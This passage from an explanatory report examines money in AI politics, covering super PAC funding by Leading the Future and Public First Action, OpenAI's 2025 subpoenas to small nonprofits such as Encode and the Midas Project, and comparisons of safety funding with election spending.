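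The condition also doesn't prevent Anthropic's gift from indirectly helping to elect candidates. Suppose Public First Action has $10 million from other donors and had planned to spend it on a campaign for new laws. If Anthropic's gift pays for that campaign instead, the group can spend the $10 million on elections.

Leading the Future hides some of its funding in the same way. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, doesn't disclose its donors. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's findings, the network has also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks federal disclosure rules. Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that, like the White House, wants less AI regulation, has pledged $100 million for the midterms, according to The Nation (2026).

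Voters can't learn much from the advertisements about the funders' disagreement over the future of AI. Koltai looked at more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many never mentioned AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also ran ads for and against Trump's side, depending on the audience.

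### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time staff that was campaigning for SB 53, California's AI transparency law. OpenAI wanted Encode's documents for its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. By October, NBC News had found that at least seven nonprofits had received similar demands.

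Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that several groups had begun opposing the company's restructuring after Musk sued, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with Musk. He described subpoenas as a normal part of a lawsuit and said deputies often deliver them.

Calvin said Musk had nothing to do with Encode, and that OpenAI was using the case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. The subpoena also asked for Calvin's private messages about SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who ran a small watchdog called the Midas Project, said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk wasn't funding him. Instead, the company asked for a list of everyone his group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring, including journalists and former employees. Johnston said insurers then refused to cover the group.

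OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk, its opponent in court, was paying for briefs against it. He had given money to one of the recipients, the Future of Life Institute, years earlier. But OpenAI didn't need messages about a state bill or the names of journalists to learn about Musk's funding, so Calvin and Johnston had the stronger argument. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on "mission alignment", wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career.

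Subpoenas like these cost a large company very little, while a nonprofit with three employees has to find a lawyer and stop other work. They also make working at such a nonprofit less appealing. A graduate choosing between a company and a small advocacy group might accept lower pay but not having to hand private messages to a company's lawyers. On 12 September 2025, while OpenAI was demanding to know who paid its critics, the Brockmans gave Leading the Future their $25 million. The public knows about that gift because the law required its disclosure.

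### What the investors get

Safety advocates respond to the charge about hidden money by arguing that accelerationism serves people who invest in AI. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in political gifts from AI companies, executives and investors, and argued that they were buying favourable policies. Leading the Future's main donors have a financial interest. An investor with $10 billion in AI companies who gives $50 million to a super PAC recovers the gift if the resulting laws raise the value of those holdings by 0.5%.

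The names of super PAC donors and the amounts they gave are public, so a voter can find out that Andreessen gave $25 million. Voters can't find out a donor's full financial interest, such as how much Andreessen would gain from a particular law, because venture funds don't have to publish a list of their own investors and outsiders can only estimate what most of the funds' holdings are worth.

Campaign Legal Center rightly includes Anthropic in its total. Molly White told NPR that the fight between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (WYSU, 2026). At a $2 trillion valuation, Anthropic's $40 million gift is 0.002% of the company's value, so a law that hurt its rivals even slightly more than itself would repay the gift. Because the sums are so small compared with the possible gains, the size of a donation is almost no evidence of whether the donor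 is sincere.

The charge is more convincing against accelerationism's donors than against its believers. Most people who put "e/acc" in their profiles have received nothing for it, and the ideas were spreading before large investors adopted them. Verdon has since raised venture capital for his chip company, Extropic, but he first argued for acceleration anonymously, when it could do little for his reputation.

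### Comparing the totals

Each camp can pick a comparison in which the other is much richer. The amounts below pay for different things, so adding them up would be a mistake.

| Money | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Research, training, salaries and computing, some of it over several years |
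| Leading the Future's super PACs, 2025–26 | $80.8 million raised, $37.6 million spent | Mostly election advertising |
| Public First Action's transfers to its super PACs, 2025–26 | $24.3 million | Mostly election advertising |
| Anthropic's share sale, November 2026 | $81.3 billion | A part of the company, whose buyers expect a profit |

An accelerationist can point out that Coefficient Giving's commitments are more than 25 times what Leading the Future spent on elections. A safety advocate can reply that investors put about 80 times as much into Anthropic in one sale, and that most of the industry's money goes to companies that worry less about the risks. Neither comparison measures influence. Anthropic will spend part of its $81.3 billion on safety research, and some of Coefficient Giving's grants pay for work that will improve AI products.

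The grants and the investment matter most to a researcher choosing a job, because they pay salaries. At $300,000 a year each, $37.6 million would employ 25 people for five years. The same money spent on elections might be wasted on a Senate race in South Carolina, or it might help decide whether states can regulate AI at all, which would affect many more than 25 jobs.
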